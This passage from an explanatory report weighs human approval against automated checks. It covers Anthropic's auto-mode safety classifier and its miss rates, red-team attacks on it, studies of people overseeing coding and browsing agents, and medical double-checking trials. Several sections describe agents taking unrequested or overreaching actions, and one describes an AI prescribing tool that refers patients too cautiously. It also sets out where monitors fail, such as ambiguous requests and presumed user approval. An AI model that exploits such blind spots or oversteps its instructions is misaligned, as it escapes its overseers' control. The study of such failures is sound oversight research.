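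Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The change is partly automatic, because users who switch off the prompts can no longer refuse one and have to interrupt instead. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found it slow, stuck or excessive.

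### One dangerous command

Anthropic measured the catch rate directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

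The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action. It blocked 89%. The published totals give the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

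The testers therefore stopped only six commands that the classifier missed. If a person had reviewed only the 116 commands that the classifier let through, they would have stopped those six, or 5%. In the opposite order, the classifier would have stopped 800 of the 910 commands that people approved. The 5% may be too low, though, because a person who sees only a few requests might be more alert than these testers were.

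Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, about 17% of the time early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue among people using coding agents. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so some of the decline could come from differences between testers who had short sessions and those who had long ones.

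The 13.6% probably understates how well developers protect their own work. The testers were paid to finish a task and had no database of their own to lose, so they had little reason to study a stranger's commands. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and even the freshest testers missed five out of six.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose their own settings, possibly based on the risk of the task. An AI model also graded the harm. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since companies get more work out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask.

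### How the classifier decides

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit files inside the project without a check, because programmers can undo such edits. Most other actions go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

The classifier's quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, which on its own would stop 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reconsiders the blocked actions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

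Anthropic tested this version on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Number | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions in which the agent went too far | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday use, but it is based on only nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

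Some of the 52 actions were in the test set because an employee had refused them. So developers working on their own projects catch dangerous actions, and the classifier may have missed some that a person had caught. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes systems. It still recommended such review in August, when it made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers.

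Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on invented dangerous actions that the safety company Apollo Research used to attack it. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions.

OpenAI has a similar system, in which a separate agent decides on requests to leave the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

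### More time and a better display

A permission prompt shows people one command and gives them a few seconds to decide. They might do better with more time and the agent's whole record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in three studies at Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company and used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

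In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could read its steps and look at screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent guessed a child's price it couldn't find, and only three of the participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants did different tasks with each display, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable.

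For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display and had 12 new participants use both this and the old one:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Each percentage covers 48 judgements, so participants made two more correct judgements with the new display. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the difference came from two correct answers they rejected with the old one. The new display made people faster and more confident, but it didn't help them find more errors. With 12 participants, even the gain in speed could be chance.

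The checklist's design may explain the confidence. It was easier to read than the full record, but the researchers filled it in from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick.

### Confident programmers

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 programmers who completed six short tasks with a coding agent and could test its work themselves. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automated tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

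They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but often they repeated the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Repeating the example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

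A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task that had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. If the effect is real, people using an agent that is usually right will quickly become less careful again after a failure.

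More skilled programmers also fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Asking about everything or about some things

If attention runs out, each harmless request uses up some of what a person needs for a dangerous one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model in which the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on how many requests came before it:

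**catch rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))**

Here n is the request's place in the day's queue and C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each additional request until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, and 10 of them are dangerous and spread evenly through the day. The company can ask the reviewer about all 100, or only about the 30 that software rates riskiest, which include nine of the dangerous ones.

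| | Ask about all 100 | Ask about the riskiest 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions the reviewer sees | 10 | 9 |
| Average catch rate | 56% | 99% |
| Dangerous actions stopped | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Dangerous actions that go ahead | 4.4 | 1.1 |

Asking about everything lets four times as many dangerous actions through, but this depends on which actions the software would otherwise ask about. If the 30 requests included only five of the dangerous actions, about five would go ahead, and asking about everything would be better.

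Turan ran the model on 125 difficult actions, two thirds of them dangerous. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent about 64% of the actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action went to review. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed reviewer fatigue. The study did not test any people.

The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but Anthropic's testers were not. Suppose the reviewer in the example catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. Asking about everything lets 8.9 of the 10 dangerous actions through, and asking about only the riskiest 30 lets 8.5 through. Asking less often is still better, but it makes little difference if the reviewer misses most dangerous actions even when fresh.

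*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a rough test of whether fewer prompts help. In the experiment, 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

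| | Approve every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

In the automated group, a model let eight actions through and asked the user about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. These users saw fewer harmless requests but didn't block more of the unrequested actions than users who were asked about all eighteen. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so this result doesn't refute Turan's model. Blocking an unrequested action is also sometimes the wrong choice, since most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm their flight.

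The third group set rules in advance that always allowed, never allowed or required permission for actions such as spending money or deleting files. Yan had thought such rules might protect people better. But users required permission in 81% of their rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They may have read the prompts less carefully because they felt protected by their own rules, though the experiment can't show this.

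### Continuous human control

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the best case for keeping people actively involved. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong, so someone has to judge its actions as they happen. That takes skill and attention, and both decline when people let agents do the work. They want developers to build in pauses at important points and displays that help people understand what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, keep their skills in use and teach them to recognise fatigue.

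The argument about skill is strong. If advanced programmers catch three times as many hidden defects as beginners, a company whose programmers stop programming will eventually have worse reviewers.

But this doesn't mean people should approve every step. As with the sign-off rule reported at Amazon, reviewers soon have more to read than they have time for, and the experiments with actual reviewers give little reason to expect them to find most errors. Better displays might change this, but the one Microsoft Research built mainly made people more confident. Programmers can also keep up their skills by writing some code without an agent, which is probably better practice than approving commands.

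### Prompts only for irreversible or unusual actions

Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface for developers are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day and asks permission only for irreversible ones would ask about four times, few enough for a person to consider each request carefully. For the same reason, a call-back to confirm changed bank details is a better check than a second look at every invoice.

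The difficulty is deciding which actions those are. The 0.8% is itself an AI model's estimate. Turan had a model judge 125 actions in different reviewer roles, and it classified 87 as safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious one. Yan also built software that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, and it would have allowed 14% of the tools that a user had banned.

A prompt before the irreversible step can also come too late for the person approving it to spot the mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and it typically placed the error in the first fifth of the run. If an agent misreads a supplier's currency early on, the payment it later proposes may look normal. Asking people to approve the plan as well would give them an earlier chance to object, and the 39% rejection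 rate suggests they would use it.

### Automated checks and limited permissions

The strongest evidence for replacing prompts is that people caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89% of the same ones, without getting worse as sessions got longer. Limited permissions are better still where possible, because they don't depend on anyone recognising the danger. For example, an agent adding euro support to payment software can work on a copy with invented suppliers, so it can't delete the real records even if it misunderstands something. If a company's reviewer agent has to approve too many routine actions, OpenAI advises changing the sandbox first.

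Automated checks could also use evidence that agents overlook. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, but usually no agent acted on it.

However, a Claude model that checks a Claude agent may share some of its blind spots, as the supervisor in Project Vend did. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier makes the check more independent, but the classifier and the agent both still depend on what the user wrote. The 81% miss rate on ambiguous requests is a reason to be cautious with unclear instructions. Permissions can also be wrong, as when Amazon's Kiro had more access than it should have. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include both minimal permissions and human oversight among ten principles for managing agents.

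Limiting an agent's permissions helps least when its job requires the dangerous action. An agent that pays the factory's suppliers needs access to money. Even if it has to ask before paying a new account, a prompt that shows only the supplier's name, the amount and an account number gives the person no more evidence than the agent had. The person would still have to make the call-back to the supplier before clicking "approve".

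## Trials of a second checker in medicine

A company rarely learns what its second approver adds, because it almost never handles similar payments both with and without one. Medical researchers have made this comparison several times. To find errors, they can compare the doctor's order on file with what the nurse gave. If a radiologist overlooks a cancer, it is often found later and recorded in a registry.

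### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient gets it, especially if the patient is a child. The second nurse's check can be independent or primed. Suppose a doctor orders 15 mg of a drug and the first nurse misreads it as 50 mg. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order herself, works out the dose and then looks at the syringe, where she can see that it holds too much. In a primed check, the first nurse asks her to confirm 50 mg, and she sees 50 mg in the syringe and agrees. The Revlon payment also went through a primed check, since the checker told the manager where the principal was going before the manager approved the payment.

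*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) examined how often each kind of check happens and whether it helps. Observers with nursing or pharmacy training watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. They recorded each drug, dose and method without seeing the patient's chart. A reviewer who did not know which doses a second nurse had checked then compared these records with the charts. Any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except giving the drug at the wrong time.

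Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses, with no details shared between nurses beforehand. A second nurse checked nearly all of these doses, but only 36 of the checks (1% of the doses) were independent. Almost all the others were primed, meaning the nurses had shared details first.

| | Doses | Doses with at least one error | Errors per 100 doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check required and done | 3,332 | 41% | 72 |
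| Check required but missing or incomplete | 231 | 42% | 71 |
| Check optional and done | 416 | 26% | 29 |
| Check optional, missing or incomplete | 1,161 | 34% | 37 |

Where policy required a second nurse to do a check, the check made no measurable difference to the number of errors or their potential severity. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital, or A$2.7 million a year.

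The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit, though. Only 231 doses went without the required check, so the estimate is imprecise. After adjusting for factors such as the nurse's experience and interruptions, the odds of an error with the check could have been anywhere from 35% lower to 21% higher than without it. Nurses may also have skipped the check mainly for easy doses. If so, the checked doses were harder to get right, and equal error rates would hide some benefit.

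Errors were less common when checks were optional and nurses chose to ask a colleague, although nearly all of these checks were primed too. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked most often, which suggests that nurses asked when they were unsure. A second person probably helps more when the first has a particular doubt. But nurses who ask for help may also be more careful, and the researchers couldn't adjust for that.

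If the check caused the whole difference, it prevented about eight errors per 100 doses. Each dose of these drugs took about 5.5 minutes to check, so preventing one error took roughly 70 minutes of a nurse's time. That seems like a lot of time to prevent a trivial error, though not a serious one, and most of the errors were minor.

### Earlier studies and a trial of independence

Other research on double-checking is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three of them good. One of the three didn't compare error rates. Another, from a Finnish hospital, found that the odds of an error were less than half as high when two nurses checked. The third was a simulation in which 33% of nurse pairs caught a wrong dose, compared with 9% of nurses using a single check. But the two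 groups handled different drugs, and the gap in detection rates could have been due to chance. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, objected to the review's conclusion that there was insufficient evidence for double-checking. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argues that the review mainly exposed a lack of good studies. The objection is fair because most of the studies didn't separate independent checks from primed ones. If nurses hardly ever checked independently in a study, it can't show that independent checks are useless.

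In a randomised simulation trial published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs. Each pair prepared some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks. The researchers had planted errors in both, which gave the nurses 640 chances to find one.

The last column of the table is a calculation of the share of errors a pair would catch if both nurses were equally good and their misses were unrelated.

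| | Caught with a single check | Caught with an independent double check | Expected if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63% | 83% | 86% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 67% | 93% |

For experienced nurses, the second check worked almost as well as the simple arithmetic predicts. For less experienced nurses it didn't help, and the apparent drop from 73% to 67% could be chance. One reason seems to be that they relaxed when they knew someone else would check. They caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two.

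So independent checking has a measurable effect, at least among experienced staff, but it took about five extra minutes per set of medicines. Researchers had also arranged for these nurses to check independently in a simulation, whereas the Sydney nurses had a written policy and did so for 1% of doses.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies to find out why nurses skip the check. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse nearby. Some nurses also thought the check unnecessary for low-risk drugs. Training and reminders got more nurses to check, but studies often counted a recorded second check as success, whether or not it was independent. Counting second signatures in an accounts department has the same flaw, because a signature doesn't show that the second person checked independently.

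Simulations of emergencies are even less encouraging. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have stopped 29 errors at the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step together and didn't notice the error.

Some evidence points the other way, but it is weak. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, those that double-checked the preparation of every drug were less likely to report frequent errors than those that double-checked only high-risk drugs. However, units that did no double-checking didn't report significantly more errors than those that double-checked every drug. If double-checking caused the difference, the units without it should have done worst. The survey also relied on units to report their own errors, and careful units may report more of them.

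### Seeing the first person's answer

Primed checks are sometimes useful. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for rare targets, a task designed to resemble reading mammograms (breast X-rays). In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other.

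In the first experiment, the second checker couldn't see what the first had marked. Both spent more time and found more targets than people working alone, although Cymek had expected them to put in less effort. They also raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, second checkers could see the first checkers' marks and spent less time searching than the first checkers did. They found about as many targets, with fewer false alarms, and pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

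This suggests that showing the second checker the first answer saves effort and may help people reject false alarms. That could be useful for reviewing fraud alerts, most of which are false. It is a poor choice when the main danger is something the first checker overlooked, because the second will probably spend less time looking for it. The participants were laboratory volunteers, though, and professional radiologists may behave differently.

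### Replacing one of two radiologists

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Most countries are short of breast radiologists, so researchers in Sweden tested whether AI could take over part of the second reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, called MASAI.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to one of two groups. In the first, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the second, AI software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each of the 7.2% that scored 10. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

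Besides sorting scans, the software marked suspicious areas on those that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were instructed to read the scan before turning them on. They therefore formed their own view of where a tumour might be before seeing the software's marks.

| | Two radiologists | AI sorting and marks |
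|---|---|---|
| Women included in the analysis | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| False positives (recalled without cancer) | 765 | 772 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 93 | 82 |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false positives.

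The radiologists' decisions still greatly affected how many women were recalled. The software flagged 655 scans as extra-high risk, and radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them. If the clinics had automatically recalled everyone with a score of 10, they would have called back about 3,800 women instead of 1,110. So the trial supports removing one reader from most scans, but not both.

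### Cancers that appear between screenings

The number of cancers found at screening can't show whether the software misses dangerous cancers that the second radiologist used to catch. Suppose the radiologist caught 40 fast-growing cancers that nobody else noticed, and the software that replaced the radiologist finds 100 slow-growing ones instead. The clinic finds 60 more cancers, but 40 women with the more dangerous kind are not diagnosed at screening.

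Many of those 40 women would notice a lump before their next screening. Doctors call a cancer diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one an interval cancer. If the removed reader had been catching cancers that would otherwise be missed, interval cancers should rise. They are the equivalent of payments found to be fraudulent after a company drops an approver.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with two radiologists. The AI-supported readings also caught a larger share of the cancers that had appeared by the end of follow-up, 80.5% against 73.8%.

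The 12% drop in interval cancers could easily be chance, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the drop as "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial. The researchers set out to show that the new method was not much worse, which they defined as ruling out an increase of 20% or more. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the method narrowly passed. An 18% increase would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

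The number of interval cancers is also an imprecise measure of how many cancers screening missed, because some grow quickly after the scan. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* lists several reasons why screening misses a cancer, including dense breast tissue and errors by radiologists. If, for example, no reader could have seen half of the interval cancers, an 18% increase overall could reflect a 36% increase in the avoidable half.

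The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers wouldn't have caused symptoms within two years. Radiologists might have found them at the next screening, in which case earlier treatment may help, or the cancers might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and that there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which gives some reason for optimism. Results from later screenings will provide more evidence.

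However, radiologists using AI found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, than the other group did (31 compared with 40). This difference could also be chance, but a good overall result can hide a gap like this. A company that replaces a reviewer with software should therefore check each kind of fraud separately, because the software may catch more duplicate invoices but fewer fake suppliers.

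### What replaced the second person

In Sydney, the required second check had no measurable benefit, but nearly all of these checks were primed, meaning the first checker had shared information that could influence the second. In Sweden, radiologists did 48,444 fewer readings without a measurable increase in missed cancers. The reasons for the two results were different, so together they don't show that second checkers are a waste of money.

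In the Swedish clinics, software analysed almost every scan before a radiologist opened it, which made it an independent first check. Two people still read the riskiest scans, and the clinics returned to the standard procedure for the 342 scans the software failed to analyse. The trial didn't test sending every scan to one radiologist without these checks, so it gives no reason to expect that to work well.

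The trial also cannot show how much of the improvement came from sorting and how much from the marks. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, that combined AI with human readers differently. Detection in those studies rose by only 4% to 5% compared with two radiologists without AI. The researchers suggest that the larger gain in their trial may come from different software or from letting radiologists see the scores and marks while reading. A company that buys fraud-scoring software should therefore test it in the process its reviewers will use, since a score that works in one process may add little in another.

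If the Sydney hospital followed the Swedish example, it might use software to compare every dose with the order and the child's weight, and require an independent second check only for the most dangerous drugs. Experienced nurses would then have more time to do those checks properly. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend concentrating the requirement on higher-risk situations. None of the studies described here tested this combination, but nurses would have fewer checks to do, and it would be more realistic to insist that those checks be independent.

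### Limits for payments and software

Clinics are a favourable setting for this kind of change. Most of the Swedish radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening scans, and all the scans came from one make of machine and went through one version of the software. Researchers also tracked the results. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which showed that cancer detection had not fallen. Few companies monitor results this closely after they remove an approver, and the AI models behind their agents may change several times a year.

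People may also change how they use the software. The gain in cancer detection was larger in the full trial than in the interim analysis, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more. The added trust apparently helped here, but after several years it could lead them to search low-risk scans less carefully. The next generation of radiologists will have less practice reading without AI, the loss of skill that Bainbridge worried about.

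Larger studies should help resolve some of these doubts. In November 2026 England launched a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening.

Even a perfect medical trial couldn't show how well a check would work against fraud. Fraudsters adjust their invoices to avoid what the software flags, whereas tumours don't change their appearance when low-scoring scans get only one reader. The catch rate measured in a trial is therefore likely to fall once criminals learn what gets flagged. Fraud can also stay hidden longer than a missed cancer, so even two years of follow-up might not reveal what the removed approver would have caught.

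Medical studies are a better guide to honest mistakes, such as a mistyped amount or a wrong setting, than to fraud, because honest mistakes, like medication errors, don't adapt to the checks. But hospitals also use double-checks to prevent staff from stealing opioids and other controlled drugs. Westbrook and colleagues measured errors in the doses patients received, not thefts, so a hospital that dropped the second nurse because of their results could lose this protection without noticing.

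## How to test a check before removing it

Medical researchers needed thousands of patients to measure what a second checker adds, but a company can learn a lot about its own checks from simpler tests. It can log what its reviewers catch, plant errors for them to find, run the new software alongside them, and finally skip the check for some items. It makes sense to run the tests in this order because only the last one deliberately lets real errors through.

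### Logging every catch

For two or three months, the people at the checkpoint write down everything they stop, correct or ask about. At the pump factory, the accounts payable clerk would log the $300 overcharge and the phone call in which she asked a supplier why it had billed twice for one delivery. Informal catches like that call are the easiest to lose, because the payment system has no record of them. The warehouse clerk and others who notice problems in passing should keep a log too.

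Each entry should include how the person noticed the problem. Software can probably catch a problem that a clerk found by comparing two documents, but probably not one she found because she knew the loading dock was closed that day.

Someone then has to find out whether a later control would have caught the same item. Reviewers can't judge this well themselves, and they have an obvious interest in the answer. A better way is to run a copy of the uncorrected invoice through the remaining steps, with a block that prevents payment. An invented log might look like this:

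| Problem | Caught at the checkpoint | Also caught by a later control | Unique catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate invoice | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Wrong price | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Service that nobody received | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fraudulent bank details | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only 17 of the clerk's 70 catches prevented a loss. The company could have software search for duplicates now, but it should examine the last two rows much more closely before changing anything.

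Tracing should also show what else depends on the check. In 2021, Citigroup's trading company switched off checks that seemed redundant and unknowingly disabled a control against duplicate orders.

A log can't show what the reviewers missed. The clerk's 70 catches could be nearly all the bad invoices or a tenth of them.

### Planting errors

A company can measure the catch rate by planting errors. Airport software routinely inserts an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. If the screener does, the software identifies the image as fake, and the screener has to inspect the bag again without it.

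*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, has the best evidence on how well planted fakes test a check. It covers 1.2 million fake threats that one European airport showed to 728 screeners over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the fakes also did better in the covert tests, so the fakes measured a real skill. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes.

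A company should therefore treat a seeded catch rate as somewhat too high, because some of the fakes were probably too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger), screeners rated 34% of a sample of projected threat images as visibly artificial or unrealistic. Catch rates also depend heavily on the difficulty of the test. In the covert tests, the odds of finding an item were about one-eighth as high in the hardest tests as in the easiest.

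Seeded invoices should therefore copy real errors and frauds, including hard ones, such as a perfect invoice with one changed account number. The company also has to replace them regularly. The catch rate on the airport's fakes rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images.

Reviewers should encounter the planted test cases during their normal work rather than in a quiet test session. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which screeners' catch rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. In accounts payable, the equivalent period of high workload is probably the last afternoon of the month.

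The seeds should also be rare, because people are worse at finding things they seldom see. The invented company from the start of this reference receives 100,000 invoices a year, 100 of them bad. If it plants 100 seeds in one week, about 5% of that week's invoices are fake, and the reviewers will soon be more alert than usual. If it spreads the seeds over a year, they only double the number of bad invoices.

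A test needs at least about 100 seeds. That company's review pays for itself only if it catches more than 20% of bad invoices. If reviewers find 30 of 100 seeds, the true catch rate on such items is probably between 21% and 40%, so even the low end is just above 20%. If they find 6 of 20, also 30%, the range is 12% to 54%, and the company still doesn't know whether to keep the review.

Judging individual reviewers takes many more planted errors than judging the checkpoint as a whole. Buser and colleagues needed roughly 100 fakes per screener before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend reaching 80% before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, which took between 159 and 324 fakes per screener. Most accounts departments couldn't plant that many errors for every clerk, so they should use planted errors to judge only the checkpoint.

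### Running software and people side by side

If software is going to replace the reviewers, the next step is to have both judge the same items while only the reviewers' decisions take effect. Utah has tested medical AI in roughly this way since January 2026. The state lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, and in the first phase a physician must authorise every renewal.

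Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months as percentages. Converted to 1,000 requests, they look like this:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second would have renewed | 43 |
| Renew | Both physicians wanted more information | 22 |
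| Refer to a physician | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a physician | Physician found this too cautious | 87 |

The disagreements are more useful than the overall agreement rate. The AI was too cautious about four times as often as two physicians thought it too quick to renew. Overcaution is the safer mistake, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as calling it "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The 43 requests in the second row also show that physicians disagree with each other, so a company shouldn't count every disagreement as a software error.

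Only the disputed renewals went to a second physician, so this extra review could raise the AI's score but never lower it. A fairer design would also send the second physician a random sample of the renewals that the first physician had approved.

The physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, both it and the physician might wrongly approve the renewal, and this would count as agreement in the pilot. A reviewer would do better to collect some evidence independently and decide before seeing the software's answer, much as the Swedish radiologists had to read a scan before turning on the AI's marks. At the factory, someone could settle disagreements by phoning the supplier.

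The sample was small, and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has started an independent review.

A test needs to measure the severity of disagreements as well as their number, because one may concern a comma and another $900 million. In the refill pilot, Doctronic sorted disagreements by medical risk. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, none of the reported cases ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk".

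Results from parallel running apply only to the version a company tested. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing where it was too cautious. This is sensible, but the tuned system may also approve more requests that it should have referred, so the company has to repeat the comparison. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns in TechTarget's article that vendors may make significant changes to an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny.

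### Skipping the check at random

Parallel running shows what the software would have decided, but not how much money the company would have lost. To measure the loss, the company has to skip the check for some real items and compare their outcomes with those of checked items, as the Swedish screening trial did with the second radiologist.

The test should start where mistakes would lose little money, for example with invoices under $1,000 from established suppliers whose bank details haven't changed. Software sends a random 10% of these straight to payment, and clerks review the rest as before. Clerks shouldn't choose which invoices to skip, because they would tend to skip the easy ones.

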